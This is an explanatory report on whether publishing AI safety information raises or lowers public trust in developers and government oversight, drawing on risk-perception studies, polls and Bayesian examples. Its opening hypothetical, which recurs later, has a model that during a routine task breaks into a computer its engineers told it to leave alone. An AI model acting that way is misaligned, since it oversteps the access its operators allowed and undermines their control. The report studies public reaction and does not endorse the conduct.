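# How public trust in AI developers and government oversight changes when safety information is disclosed

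## What trust and disclosure mean here, and how each is measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems for dangerous behaviour, and some publish the results even when they are bad. Suppose a company reports that one of its models, during a routine task, broke into a computer that the engineers had told it to leave alone. A member of the public who hears this cannot inspect the model or the company, but still has to decide whether to trust the company less because its model misbehaved or more because the company admitted what happened.

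Researchers have studied decisions of this kind for decades, mostly about nuclear power, food and medicines. The organisation being judged may be a company or a government agency. Here, *sponsor* means either one, as the single body that develops, promotes or is responsible for a technology. *Disclosure* means safety information becoming public, whoever releases it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

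*Trust* is willingness to rely on an organization whose conduct one cannot check. Someone who could read a company's logs and rerun its tests would not need to trust it. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) give the example of a person who checks the weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her decision depends on whether she thinks the forecaster can predict rain and will report the prediction honestly. She has never met the forecaster, so she relies on the training and expertise associated with the role. Eiser and White call this role-based trust, as opposed to the trust people have in friends and family. Trust in an AI developer is also role-based, even when the developer has a famous chief executive.

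*Trustworthiness* means that the sponsor is actually competent, honest and careful of the public's interests. Opinion polls cannot measure it. YouGov's 2026 question about the leaders of major AI companies, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, uses the word but measures trust, because respondents do not know enough to determine whether the leaders are trustworthy. A rise in trust after a disclosure is therefore not good news in itself, and a disclosure that lowers trust in a careless company benefits the public.

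*Acceptance* is willingness to use, host or permit the technology, and it can move differently from trust in the sponsor. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling company Morning Consult, found that the share of US adults who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Trust in the leading AI brands fell during the last six months of that period. People can also trust a company and still oppose having its data centre near their home.

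*Baseline trust* is the general level of trust in a sponsor before a given piece of news, and *marginal trust* is the change in trust which that news causes. A candid report may therefore increase trust in a company that people still distrust overall. Eiser and White complained that most research had studied baseline trust, meaning who is trusted and why, when the least trusted already knew they were distrusted and wanted to know how to become more trusted.

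Changes in marginal trust can also spread beyond the sponsor who caused them. In one experiment, Eiser and White asked participants how much they trusted doctors and other kinds of risk manager in general. They then described individual members of these groups who had made right or wrong judgments, and asked the general question again. When a doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably, and trust in doctors in general fell by less. Eiser and White called these results preliminary. If trust in AI developers works the same way, an accident at one developer could also reduce trust in its competitors.

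### The three judgements behind trust

Researchers have proposed many qualities linked to trust in a risk manager. Eiser and White name sixteen, from care and competence to predictability and sympathy. Statistical analyses of how people's answers cluster reduce the list to two or three. Eiser and White take their summary from Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997), who list knowledge and expertise, care and concern, and openness and honesty. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) had proposed a very similar set for trust in general, consisting of ability, benevolence and integrity. The two sets don't match exactly, because a company that keeps a security flaw secret to honor a promise to a customer may show integrity but is not being open.

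The scheme helps explain why the break-in case is hard. The report is evidence of the company's openness, but also evidence against its ability, since the company failed to control its model. What the report implies about care depends on what the company did next. A person's trust may rise or fall, depending on which of these judgements matters most to them.

In Laughlin's May 2026 survey, 24% of US adults agreed that AI companies are innovative and their technology impressive. Only 13% agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products may do, and 13% agreed that they are upfront about limitations and risks. The companies scored lowest on care and openness, where Eiser and White also found industry weak twenty years earlier.

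Such findings show that people who think a company is honest also trust it, but not that the perceived honesty produced the trust. People may have trusted the company first, for other reasons, and judged it honest as a result. Eiser and White acknowledge this problem, which a survey taken at a single point in time cannot solve.

### How disclosures differ

The most important difference is who makes the matter public first. In *self-disclosure* it is the sponsor, and in *exposure* it is a victim, journalist, regulator or insider. If a company publishes an incident report the day after a victim has gone to the newspapers, the report is a reply to an exposure, even if it is candid.

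Disclosures also differ in whether the news is good or bad, and in whether it concerns a single event or a standing policy. When Eiser and White classified statements about nuclear plants, they counted an accident at a plant in another state as an event and the careful selection and training of employees as a policy. They expected policies to matter more, because a policy covers many occasions and so reveals more about the people who run the plant. In their experiment to test this, policies raised or lowered trust by an average of 1.68 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and events by 1.19. For an AI developer, a rule that no model goes on sale before it passes a certain test would be a policy, and the delay of one model that failed the test would be an event.

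Finally, outsiders can check only some disclosures. The public could learn of the imaginary break-in through four kinds of document, which differ on all these points. The company might describe it in a *system card*, the document in which an AI developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults, or in a separate incident report. An *independent evaluator*, a body outside the developer that tests models or examines incidents and reports what it finds, might describe it. Or an employee might pass the internal emails to a journalist.

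| Document | Who speaks first | Good or bad news | Event or policy | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Both | Both: test results and safety rules | In part, by rerunning tests on the released model |
| Incident report | The developer, unless a victim or journalist was quicker | Bad | Event | Seldom in full, since the developer holds the logs |
| Independent evaluator's report | The evaluator, or the developer if it has already spoken | Either | Either | The evaluator has checked; the public must trust the evaluator |
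| Leak | An insider or journalist | Usually bad | Either | Outsiders may confirm that a document is genuine but lack its context |

These categories overlap in real documents. For instance, an evaluator may depend on the developer for access to the model, and a reader who knows this may see the evaluator's report as partly a self-disclosure by the developer.

### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is with a single poll question. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reported for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that 33% of US adults in November 2026 had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests. Most of this group had only a fair amount of confidence (29% of adults), while 4% of adults had a great deal, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026),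 an article on a local news site.

A single question about trust also doesn't specify what the trust is for. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or more. About six weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked about particular tasks in another survey, and 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% to make ethical decisions. Respondents may also answer a different question from the one asked. Eiser and White surveyed the public about the risks of mobile phones and found high trust in friends and family as a source of information on those risks, although respondents believed they knew more than their friends did. Eiser and White suspect that respondents were really saying whether they trusted their friends in general.

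Multi-item scales are meant to fix this by averaging answers to several related questions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses 2023 survey data from 1,099 US adults. Its scale for trust in AI companies combines three questions: how far the respondent trusts the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its present and future versions. In the terms above, these cover general trust, care and ability. The scale has no question about honesty, the judgement one would most expect a disclosure to affect.

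Researchers usually check such a scale with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers to the separate questions rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.76 for trust in companies and 0.90 for trust in AI technologies, but only 0.64 for trust in government. Asked directly how far they trusted governments as a part of AI systems, people gave an average of 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the midpoint of 4. When Bullock and colleagues averaged this answer with two others, on whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the score rose to 4.24. A person can believe that the government has the power to regulate AI without trusting it to use that power well. The choice of measure also changed the findings. People with more trust on the direct question were somewhat less keen to slow AI development (a correlation of −0.28), but this relation almost vanished on the combined scale (−0.05).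 Bullock and colleagues recognized this problem and ran their main analysis with both measures.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a disclosure by asking people to react to imagined news, which polls and scales don't do. For example, Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 hypothetical statements about a nuclear plant and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. This method measures marginal trust directly and lets researchers control exactly what people learn. But participants are predicting their own reactions, and they consider one item at a time, without hearing a critic's competing account or learning of a second accident the following month.

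Studies of secrecy measure what people think of concealment they have learned about, not how they view an organisation whose secret is never exposed. Eiser and White described a plant whose managers evacuated the staff after a false fire alarm and did not inform the neighbours. The participants knew about the silence because the experimenters had told them, whereas real neighbours would know only if somebody exposed it.

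The remaining method is to survey people before and after real news, using either the same people or a new sample each time. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited about 1,000 Americans a month for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They measured trust in AI with a three-item scale and willingness to adopt it with a separate five-item scale. New monthly samples can show that average trust has changed, but not whether everyone changed a little or some people changed a lot. If half the public gained trust while the other half lost it, the average might not change at all.

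Researchers can distinguish these cases with a panel survey, which questions the same respondents more than once. Eiser and two colleagues happened to send out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and they questioned the same people again afterwards. However, they asked about opposition to existing and new plants, which measures acceptance rather than trust.

Panels can also mismeasure trust because of who joins them. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports a response rate of 89% among the members of its standing panel sampled for one November wave, but only 3% after counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Pollsters can weight the answers to match the population in age or education, but if people who distrust institutions also tend to refuse surveys, weighting won't remove all of the error, and the panel will overstate public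 trust.

### Trust in AI, in AI companies and in a chief executive

Much of the confusion about trust in AI comes from treating different questions as one. Morning Consult asked Americans, "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?", and Laughlin reports that 63% answered a little or not at all. A poll of adults aged 18 to 34 by the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and listed nine executives. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Morning Consult asked about a technology, which people may distrust because it makes mistakes, while Generation Lab asked about a person's conduct. A frank report of the break-in could lower trust in AI but raise trust in the company that wrote it, and a poll that asked only about AI would show only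 the drop.

Measured trust in AI companies also varies with the question. Laughlin uses net trust, the share of people who trust a body minus the share who distrust it. AI companies as a group scored −14 when Morning Consult asked whether they could be trusted to use AI responsibly. At nearly the same time, ten leading AI brands averaged +8.5 when people rated each by name on whether it would do the right thing. The two questions were worded differently, and a brand such as Gemini presumably benefits from what people already think of Google.

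Many respondents also have no view to report. In Laughlin's data, 73% of US adults had no opinion of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Yet *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*, in the Financial Express, reports that about 76% of respondents in the Generation Lab poll distrusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The age groups differ, but most of these young people had probably not formed a judgement of Amodei himself. The published figures for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, 35% trust and 65% distrust, add up to 100%, so they include no separate share for people who had never heard of him.

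Whether Altman or Amodei ranks higher depends on the question. Altman came out ahead in the Generation Lab poll, but *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from the consultancy Veleonis, put registered voters' general opinion at −51 for Altman and −33 for Amodei. Awareness also varies, and researchers at Caltech found men about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have heard of Anthropic. This complicates the study of disclosure, because a disclosure that makes the news also introduces the company to people who did not know it. Trust in the company may then appear to change only because the group of people with an opinion of it has changed.

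### Four views of what disclosure does

There are four main views of how safety disclosure affects trust in a sponsor:

1. Disclosure costs more trust than it earns, because, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued, trust is easier to destroy than to create.
2. Openness protects trust even when the news is bad, and concealment destroys it.
3. People read a disclosure through the trust they already have, so that the same news can leave believers and sceptics as far apart as before.
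4. Outside control earns trust, because people rely on a sponsor more readily when somebody else has the power to inspect it and stop it.

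## The view that safety disclosure costs more trust than it earns

A company's report on a new AI model may describe forty safety tests that went well and two that went badly. Anyone who expects the report to reduce trust in the company must think the two failures will influence the public more than the forty successes. Slovic (1993) made the classic argument for this belief in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. He was explaining public opposition to nuclear power and other feared technologies, not advising companies on what to publish.

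Slovic wanted to explain why Americans worried more about technological risks than before, even though they had become healthier and their country spent heavily on safety. Many experts blamed public ignorance, but Slovic thought that people judged a hazard largely by whether they trusted its managers, and that American public life destroyed this trust faster than anyone could build it. He called the psychological part of his argument the *asymmetry principle*, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Trust grows slowly, he wrote, but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake".

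### The study of 45 news items

In April 1992, Slovic and his colleagues showed 103 people, mostly students, their 45 statements about a nuclear plant. The participants imagined the plant was in their community and rated how strongly each piece of news would raise or lower their trust, from 1 (a very small effect) to 7 (a very powerful one).

Many of the items came in opposite pairs, such as good and poor record keeping. For news that people living near the plant were less healthy than average, 50.0% of participants rated the effect on their trust at 6 or 7, compared with only 18.3% for news that the neighbours were healthier than average. The only good news that built much trust was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down, and 38.4% rated its effect as very powerful. Such a board gives people control rather than reassuring information,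 so this result is also evidence for the view that outside control earns trust.

Slovic published only the most extreme ratings, which might have exaggerated the difference. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalyzed his data using every answer. On a scale from −7 to +7, the bad news had an average effect on trust of −4.73 and the good news +3.07. Bad news still had the larger effect, but it was only about one and a half times as large.

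If the effects of good and bad news simply added up, a ratio of that size would mean that three average pieces of good news almost cancelled two pieces of bad news, and the company with forty good results and two bad ones would gain much more trust than it lost. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that also put the asymmetry at about 1.5 for people who work with robots. It adds that the final level of trust may depend on how often good and bad events occur and on whether there are ways to repair the damage. But Slovic's participants rated each item as if it were the only news they had heard, so nobody knows whether the effects add up. A passed safety test is probably also duller than most of the good news on his list.

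Some items reduced trust much more than others. In Eiser and White's ranking, participants lost little trust on hearing that the plant's officials lived far away, or that a serious accident had occurred but the staff had controlled it. They lost far more on hearing that employees had been drunk on the job. Any prediction about how disclosure affects trust therefore depends on what the sponsor has to disclose.

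### Why bad news might count for more

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. One is that people notice bad events more easily. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day and can be reported as a story. People hardly notice a good safety record because it contains no such distinct events. Slovic illustrated this by asking how many positive events a nuclear plant produces in a day of safe operation, a question with no sensible answer.

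White and Eiser's work supports this explanation. They expected the asymmetry to be weaker for policies than for events because good and bad policies are about equally vague. The table shows the average size of the change in trust, regardless of direction, separately for good and bad news in Slovic's data and in White and Eiser's new study.

| Study and scale | Kind of news | Good news | Bad news |
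|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data, up to 7 points | Events | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Slovic's data, up to 7 points | Policies | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New study, up to 3 points | Events | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New study, up to 3 points | Policies | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In both studies, bad news about events affected trust about twice as much as good news. For policies, the difference was small in Slovic's data and disappeared in the new study. The new study was small (the published statistics imply about 36 people), but its results agree with Slovic's. The asymmetry principle therefore fits incident reports much better than rules, and a developer that publishes a binding safety rule may gain about as much trust as it would lose by publishing a lax one.

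Slovic also held that people give bad events more weight than good ones, even when they notice both equally. Psychologists call this *negativity bias*, and Eiser and White cite evidence for it from research on attention, learning and decisions under uncertainty. It also affects how people judge character, so someone may need to see many honest acts before calling a person honest, but only one or two lies before calling him a liar.

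Another reason is that people find the sources of bad news more believable. Slovic observed that people generally doubted that animal tests could predict a chemical's effects on humans, but became quite confident in a test when it found that a chemical caused cancer in animals. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), whose experiment Eiser and White describe, told people that a food colouring was either safe or harmful, and on average people trusted the message more when it reported harm. If readers treat a developer's system card the same way, they will believe its account of the two failed tests and doubt its account of the forty successes.

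Finally, distrust reinforces itself because people avoid those they distrust and so miss experiences that might change their minds. They also interpret new events through their existing beliefs, so a distrustful person can find fault even in a well-handled accident. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of Slovic's argument, because it implies that people who already trust a sponsor will find excuses for it, so bad news should reduce their trust less.

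Slovic thought these habits of mind did their harm in a society where news organisations prefer bad news, campaign groups hire their own experts, and lawsuits and public hearings openly set experts against each other. He described the resulting conflict as a side effect of participatory democracy, and noted that the French feared nuclear power about as much as Americans did but had more trust in the experts who ran it.

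He concluded that more research on a hazard can increase public concern even when most of the studies find nothing, because studies that find no danger reassure people so little. False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose scientists carry out twenty independent studies of a harmless technology, each with a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm. The chance that at least one finds harm is 64%. People who heard only about the alarming study would become more afraid of the technology, although anyone who saw all twenty results would expect a false alarm and need not worry about it.

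Policymakers have taken the principle seriously. In *Rebuilding Social Trust in the Management of Radioactive Waste*, Kasperson (2011) used it to explain to a US congressional committee why the agencies responsible for nuclear waste would struggle to regain trust. He assumed the programme would have to operate for a long time among people who distrusted it, so he proposed giving the work to a new public corporation and called for openness and independent review at every stage, rather than less disclosure.

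*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, similarly concludes that companies that disclose such risks gain little credit and may attract criticism. Its explanation, unlike Slovic's, is that most large companies acknowledge no AI risks in public, so the few that do stand out. If that is right, the penalty should shrink as more companies disclose, whereas a penalty caused by negativity bias would remain. However, the study examined what companies published and did not measure how the public reacted.

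### A worked example: accidents and clean years

Some of the asymmetry would exist without bias, because even a perfectly rational person would lose more trust after one accident than she gained from one year without one. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose a sponsor is either careful or careless, and a resident's trust is the probability she assigns to its being careful. Her trust starts at 0.70. She believes a careful sponsor has a 1% chance of an accident in any year and a careless one has a 5% chance, and she knows she will hear about any accident.

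Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how far her trust should move. The overall chance of an accident this year is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 0.022. The possibility that the sponsor is careful but unlucky accounts for 0.007 of that total, so after an accident her trust should fall from 0.70 to 0.007 ÷ 0.022, or 0.32. After a year without an accident, it should rise to 0.693 ÷ 0.978, or 0.709.

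| What happens this year | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Overall chance | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | 5% | 2.2% | 0.32 |
| No accident | 99% | 95% | 97.8% | 0.709 |

One accident takes away more than half of her trust, while one clean year adds less than one percentage point. An accident divides the odds that the sponsor is careful by 5, and a clean year multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042, so she would need about 39 clean years after an accident to return to 0.70. Her trust follows the pattern Slovic described, even though she has no negativity bias. She learns little from a clean year because she expected one from either kind of sponsor.

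Disclosure nevertheless does not lower her trust on average. Her trust has a 2.2% chance of falling to 0.318 and a 97.8% chance of rising to 0.709, so the average weighted by those chances is 0.022 × 0.318 + 0.978 × 0.709 = 0.70, exactly where she started. The average stays the same because the fall is about 44 times as large as the rise, while an accident is about 44 times less likely than a clean year.

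The result does not depend on these numbers. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the general rule that, before the evidence arrives, the expected value of a revised Bayesian belief equals the present belief. If the resident could predict that next year's news would lower her trust on average, she would already have grounds to lower it today. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) shows that Bayes' rule is the only way of revising beliefs that follows from a principle of this kind.

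A resident who does not know which kind of sponsor she has can expect her trust to stay the same on average. But a careful sponsor can expect trust of about 0.705 after one year of full disclosure, and a careless one about 0.689. As *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) explains, the expected belief in a hypothesis rises with more data if the hypothesis is true. Full disclosure therefore gradually moves trust towards careful sponsors, although an unlucky one may wait decades to benefit.

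The same reasoning casts doubt on Slovic's most striking comparison. Poor health near a nuclear plant could mean that the plant is leaking radiation, but unusually good health is hardly evidence that the plant is well run, because even a perfect plant does not make its neighbours healthier than other people. Poor health is therefore much stronger evidence about the managers, and a rational person would react more strongly to it.

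Some evidence suggests that people respond to how informative an outcome is, not only to whether it is bad. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. Each time, people saw the dots for one second, then the AI's answer and how confident it was. The colours were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could guide them. After each judgement, they learned whether they were right. The AI was overconfident for some people and underconfident for others. People adjusted their trust by different amounts after right and wrong answers, and a model of their learning indicated that they gave priority to the most informative errors in their own predictions. They were learning whether to rely on an AI's answers, which is a simpler task than judging the company that made it.

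### What the pessimistic conclusion still needs

Therefore, even if one accident affects trust more than one clean year does, it doesn't follow that disclosure reduces trust overall. Slovic also needs something that makes the average effect negative, and his four reasons include several candidates.

The simplest is that people ignore good years. Suppose the resident reacts to an accident as Bayes' rule requires but leaves her trust at 0.70 after a clean year, because she noticed nothing happen. Her expected trust after one year is then 0.692 instead of 0.70. The loss is tiny, but it recurs every year, and her trust can never recover. News organisations could produce the same effect by reporting only accidents, if their audience forgot that a year without reports was probably a year without accidents. An audience that overreacted to accidents, or refused to believe good news from the sponsor,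 would also lose trust on average.

It is uncertain whether people err in this direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people draw too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. A clean year is weak evidence, and an accident is much stronger. If the finding held for safety news, people's reactions to good and bad news would be less lopsided than the rational resident's, and disclosure might raise average trust. But Slovic argued that people don't think about clean years at all, in which case they can't draw too much from them.

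If the resident avoids the news once her trust falls to 0.32, her trust stays at that level. Average trust among many such residents would be the same as before, but some of them would permanently misjudge a careful sponsor, which is the harm. The average would fall only if distrustful people also misread the good news that did reach them, and did so more than trusting people misread the bad news.

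Trust can also fall because people were too optimistic at first. Suppose every sponsor in an industry is careless, but the public gives each a 0.70 chance of being careful. Full disclosure will then lower trust on average, as it should. The early years of a technology may often be like this, since the public has had little chance to learn how often things go wrong. If trust falls after AI developers begin to report incidents, people may only have learned that the systems are harder to control than they had assumed, so the fall alone would not show that they had overreacted.

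Even if disclosure leaves average trust unchanged, a sponsor may have good reason to fear it. Suppose a town permits a plant only while trust in its operator is above 0.50. An operator at 0.70 keeps its permit if there is no news. Full disclosure gives it a 2.2% chance each year of losing the permit, and it doesn't need the small gain in trust from a year without an accident. An operator at 0.45, however, stays below the threshold unless it discloses news that raises trust. On this reasoning, sponsors that the public already trusts have the most to lose from disclosure, and distrusted sponsors have more reason to take the risk. The sponsor's interest also differs from the town's, because the town would want to know about an accident.

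Slovic's conclusion is therefore most plausible where the news consists of separate accidents and the public hears little about normal operation. A sponsor that regularly publishes complete results, counting both failures and successes, gives its audience a better chance of judging the failures in proportion, although it cannot guarantee that anyone will report those counts.

### How far the evidence reaches

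Slovic's (1998) record of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, describes the participants as "available subjects, mostly students at the University of Oregon". They were not a sample of the American public, and none of them had to live beside the plant. People may overestimate how long a shock will affect them, and the study cannot show how much of an effect rated 6 or 7 would have remained a month later.

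Some later work extends the principle beyond nuclear power. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses about risks at work and reported results consistent with the asymmetry. They also found that open communication about those risks was important in developing the nurses' trust. Nuclear power may still have suited Slovic's argument unusually well, since many people already feared it. When White and Eiser asked about the pharmaceutical industry, the asymmetry was much weaker.

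Trust has also held up better over the long term than a strict asymmetry would imply. Eiser and White observe that if people abandoned an institution after one failure, trust would soon disappear. Trust in public institutions fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s, but then largely levelled out, and in some institutions it rose again. Either good news affects trust more than Slovic allowed, or people forget bad news.

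The most serious gap is that Slovic's study did not test disclosure itself. Participants compared bad news with good news. They did not compare an accident that the plant's managers announced with the same accident announced by a journalist or successfully hidden by the managers. The study therefore measured how much trust a sponsor loses when people learn of a fault, not how much it loses by being the one to tell them. Several of the items that damaged trust most involved deception: the plant had covered up a problem, an official had lied to the government, or someone had falsified the records.

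## The view that openness protects trust and concealment destroys it

A sponsor that has made a serious mistake can admit it or keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. Supporters of openness accept that an admission reduces trust, but they argue that concealment reduces it far more once people learn of it. The mistake itself makes people doubt the sponsor's competence, and hiding it makes them doubt its honesty too. People who think a sponsor is dishonest have little reason to believe anything else it tells them.

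### Admitted and concealed mistakes at a nuclear plant

White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, compared admitted mistakes with concealed ones, which Slovic had not done. They borrowed their categories from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as deciding whether a faint light has appeared. A manager deciding whether a plant is in danger can likewise be right in two ways, by recognizing a real danger or recognizing that the plant is safe, and wrong in two ways, by missing a danger or raising a false alarm.

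| | Managers act as if there is danger | Managers act as if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| There is danger | Hit | Miss |
| There is no danger | False alarm | All-clear |

In one experiment, reported in a working paper by Eiser and White, about 64 people (judging by the statistics) read eight short descriptions of events at a nuclear plant. The descriptions covered four outcomes, each shown once with managers who were open about it and once with managers who were not. In the open version of the false alarm, the managers shut down the plant and warned local residents, but the warning system turned out to be faulty. In the open version of the miss, they admitted in a press statement that they had been wrong to ignore corrosion in a storage tank, which had led to a toxic release. Participants rated how much each event would change their trust in the managers, from −3 to +3.

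| Events | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Open | +0.22 |
| Closed | −0.80 |
| Correct decisions (hits and all-clears) | −0.19 |
| Incorrect decisions (misses and false alarms) | −0.39 |
| Cautious decisions (hits and false alarms) | +0.37 |
| Incautious decisions (all-clears and misses) | about −0.95 |

The working paper gives the last figure as −1.96, which is probably a misprint. Every participant rated all eight events, so each pair of rows should have the same overall average, and the other figures imply a value of about −0.95.

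Whether the managers were right made no statistically significant difference to trust, mostly because of false alarms. Trust rose when the managers openly announced a false alarm, and it rose more than when they openly reported a real danger. A false alarm was also the only event they could conceal without losing trust. Concealing a miss reduced trust by far the most. Trust fell much less when the managers admitted a miss, even though people learned of a toxic release.

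These results support openness, but caution had a larger effect. Cautious decisions scored about 1.3 points higher than incautious ones, while open handling scored about 1.0 point higher than closed handling. A false alarm handled openly suggests poor ability but also care and honesty, the other two judgements behind trust, and participants evidently forgave the poor ability. A company that admits every accident but keeps taking the same risks should not expect the same response.

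Openness also did more to keep trust from falling than to raise it. Conchie and Burns found the same among their student nurses, whose trust rose less after open communication about risks than it fell after a lack of communication. This fits Slovic's asymmetry principle, that bad news affects trust more than good news does, because concealment is itself bad news about a sponsor. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has a reason to favour admitting any fault that is likely to come out anyway.

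Concealment can also make lost trust harder to regain. In the worked example about accidents and clean years, a resident whose trust had fallen from 0.70 to 0.32 needed about 39 clean years to recover it. She could learn from those years only because she knew she would hear about any accident. Suppose she discovers that careful and careless sponsors alike hide nine accidents in ten. The chance of a year with no reported accident is now 99.9% for a careful sponsor and 99.5% for a careless one. Such a year multiplies the odds that her sponsor is careful by only 1.004, so she would need about 400 of them to recover the same trust, even if the dishonesty itself did not lower it further.

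Eiser and White reported a similar pattern for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and new prescription drugs. They tested only single events, however, and warned that people might not tolerate several false alarms in a row. They also doubted that a false alarm would increase trust in a police officer who had shot an innocent suspect. The open and closed versions also differed in more than openness. The open false alarm involved a faulty warning system, while the closed one involved a suspected fire. The press statement about the corroded tank accepted blame as well as giving information, so some of the apparent benefit of openness may have come from accepting blame.

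### Candid messages and willingness to accept a technology

Research on vaccines has tested openness on much larger samples. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, whose plans were registered before the data were collected. The experiments compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with messages that openly described its good or bad features.

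*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, describes messages about a hypothetical vaccine. The vague messages used phrases such as "sufficiently effective". The open negative ones said, for example, that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. An open positive message gave an efficacy of 70%, with serious side effects in one person in 10,000.

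Messages that were open about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Petersen explained in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who receive vague messages feel that someone may be misleading them. He called the hesitancy that follows an open negative message "reason-based". A health authority can answer a specific worry about side effects, but a general suspicion contains no specific claim to answer.

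It is less clear that openness increased trust. Kerr, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, pointed out that an early version of the research had no control group. Without one, a comparison between two messages cannot show whether the candid one raised trust or the vague one lowered it. The candid message is still the better choice for a health authority that cares about trust and has to send one of them, but publishing bad news may not make the authority more trusted than before.

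The fall in acceptance is a more serious objection for a health authority trying to stop an epidemic. How far acceptance falls depends on what there is to disclose. Kerr and Freeman's team gave some of 2,097 UK adults detailed results from the trial of a real COVID-19 vaccine and gave others no information. One version reported that 90.1% of vaccinated people had pain at the injection site, compared with 18.8% of those who received a placebo. None of the detailed messages significantly changed people's intentions to have a vaccine. The vaccine trial had also found the vaccine about 94% effective, so the full information was mostly reassuring, while Petersen's negative messages described a vaccine with real disadvantages. It is reasonable for people to be less willing to take a worse vaccine, and a sponsor that prevents this by being vague gains more acceptance than its vaccine merits.

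A study of nuclear power shows more clearly how trust and acceptance can move in opposite directions. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 UK adults to read one of two messages about building a new nuclear plant. The persuasive message used arguments from government policy documents. The balanced message described both risks and benefits, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings.

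Readers of the balanced message rated its producers' trustworthiness at 4.63 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.35 among readers of the persuasive message. Yet readers of the persuasive message supported the plant more. Nobody had asked either group about the plant beforehand, so the persuasive text may have won support, the balanced text may have lost it, or both. Either way, a company that mainly wants permission to build has a reason to choose the persuasive message.

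The same team ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021, with 1,959 people who had not yet had one. The persuasive text, adapted from the website of Britain's National Health Service, said only that the vaccines were safe and effective. The balanced text gave trial results and said that nobody knew how long immunity would last. The two texts did not differ significantly in how trustworthy people found them or in how willing they were to have the vaccine. Most participants already thought well of the vaccines, and in both experiments the balanced text raised trust mainly among people with neutral or negative views. The 14% with the most favourable views of vaccines found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy.

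These effects were small, and the messages did not name their source. A sponsor with a long history of broken promises might gain less trust from the same message.

### Admitting uncertainty

Sponsors often don't know exactly how safe their technology is, so being open also means admitting uncertainty. Many scientists and officials fear that this makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear with short texts about unemployment, global warming and the number of tigers in India.

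In the unemployment text, all participants read that an official report had estimated that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the average ratings across all three topics, with higher scores meaning more trust.

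| What participants read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers of the report |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a statement that it was uncertain | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in its source, but the vague statement reduced both. In a second experiment, the vague statement again reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Doubling the width of the range in that experiment made little difference, perhaps because few people know what range is normal for unemployment figures.

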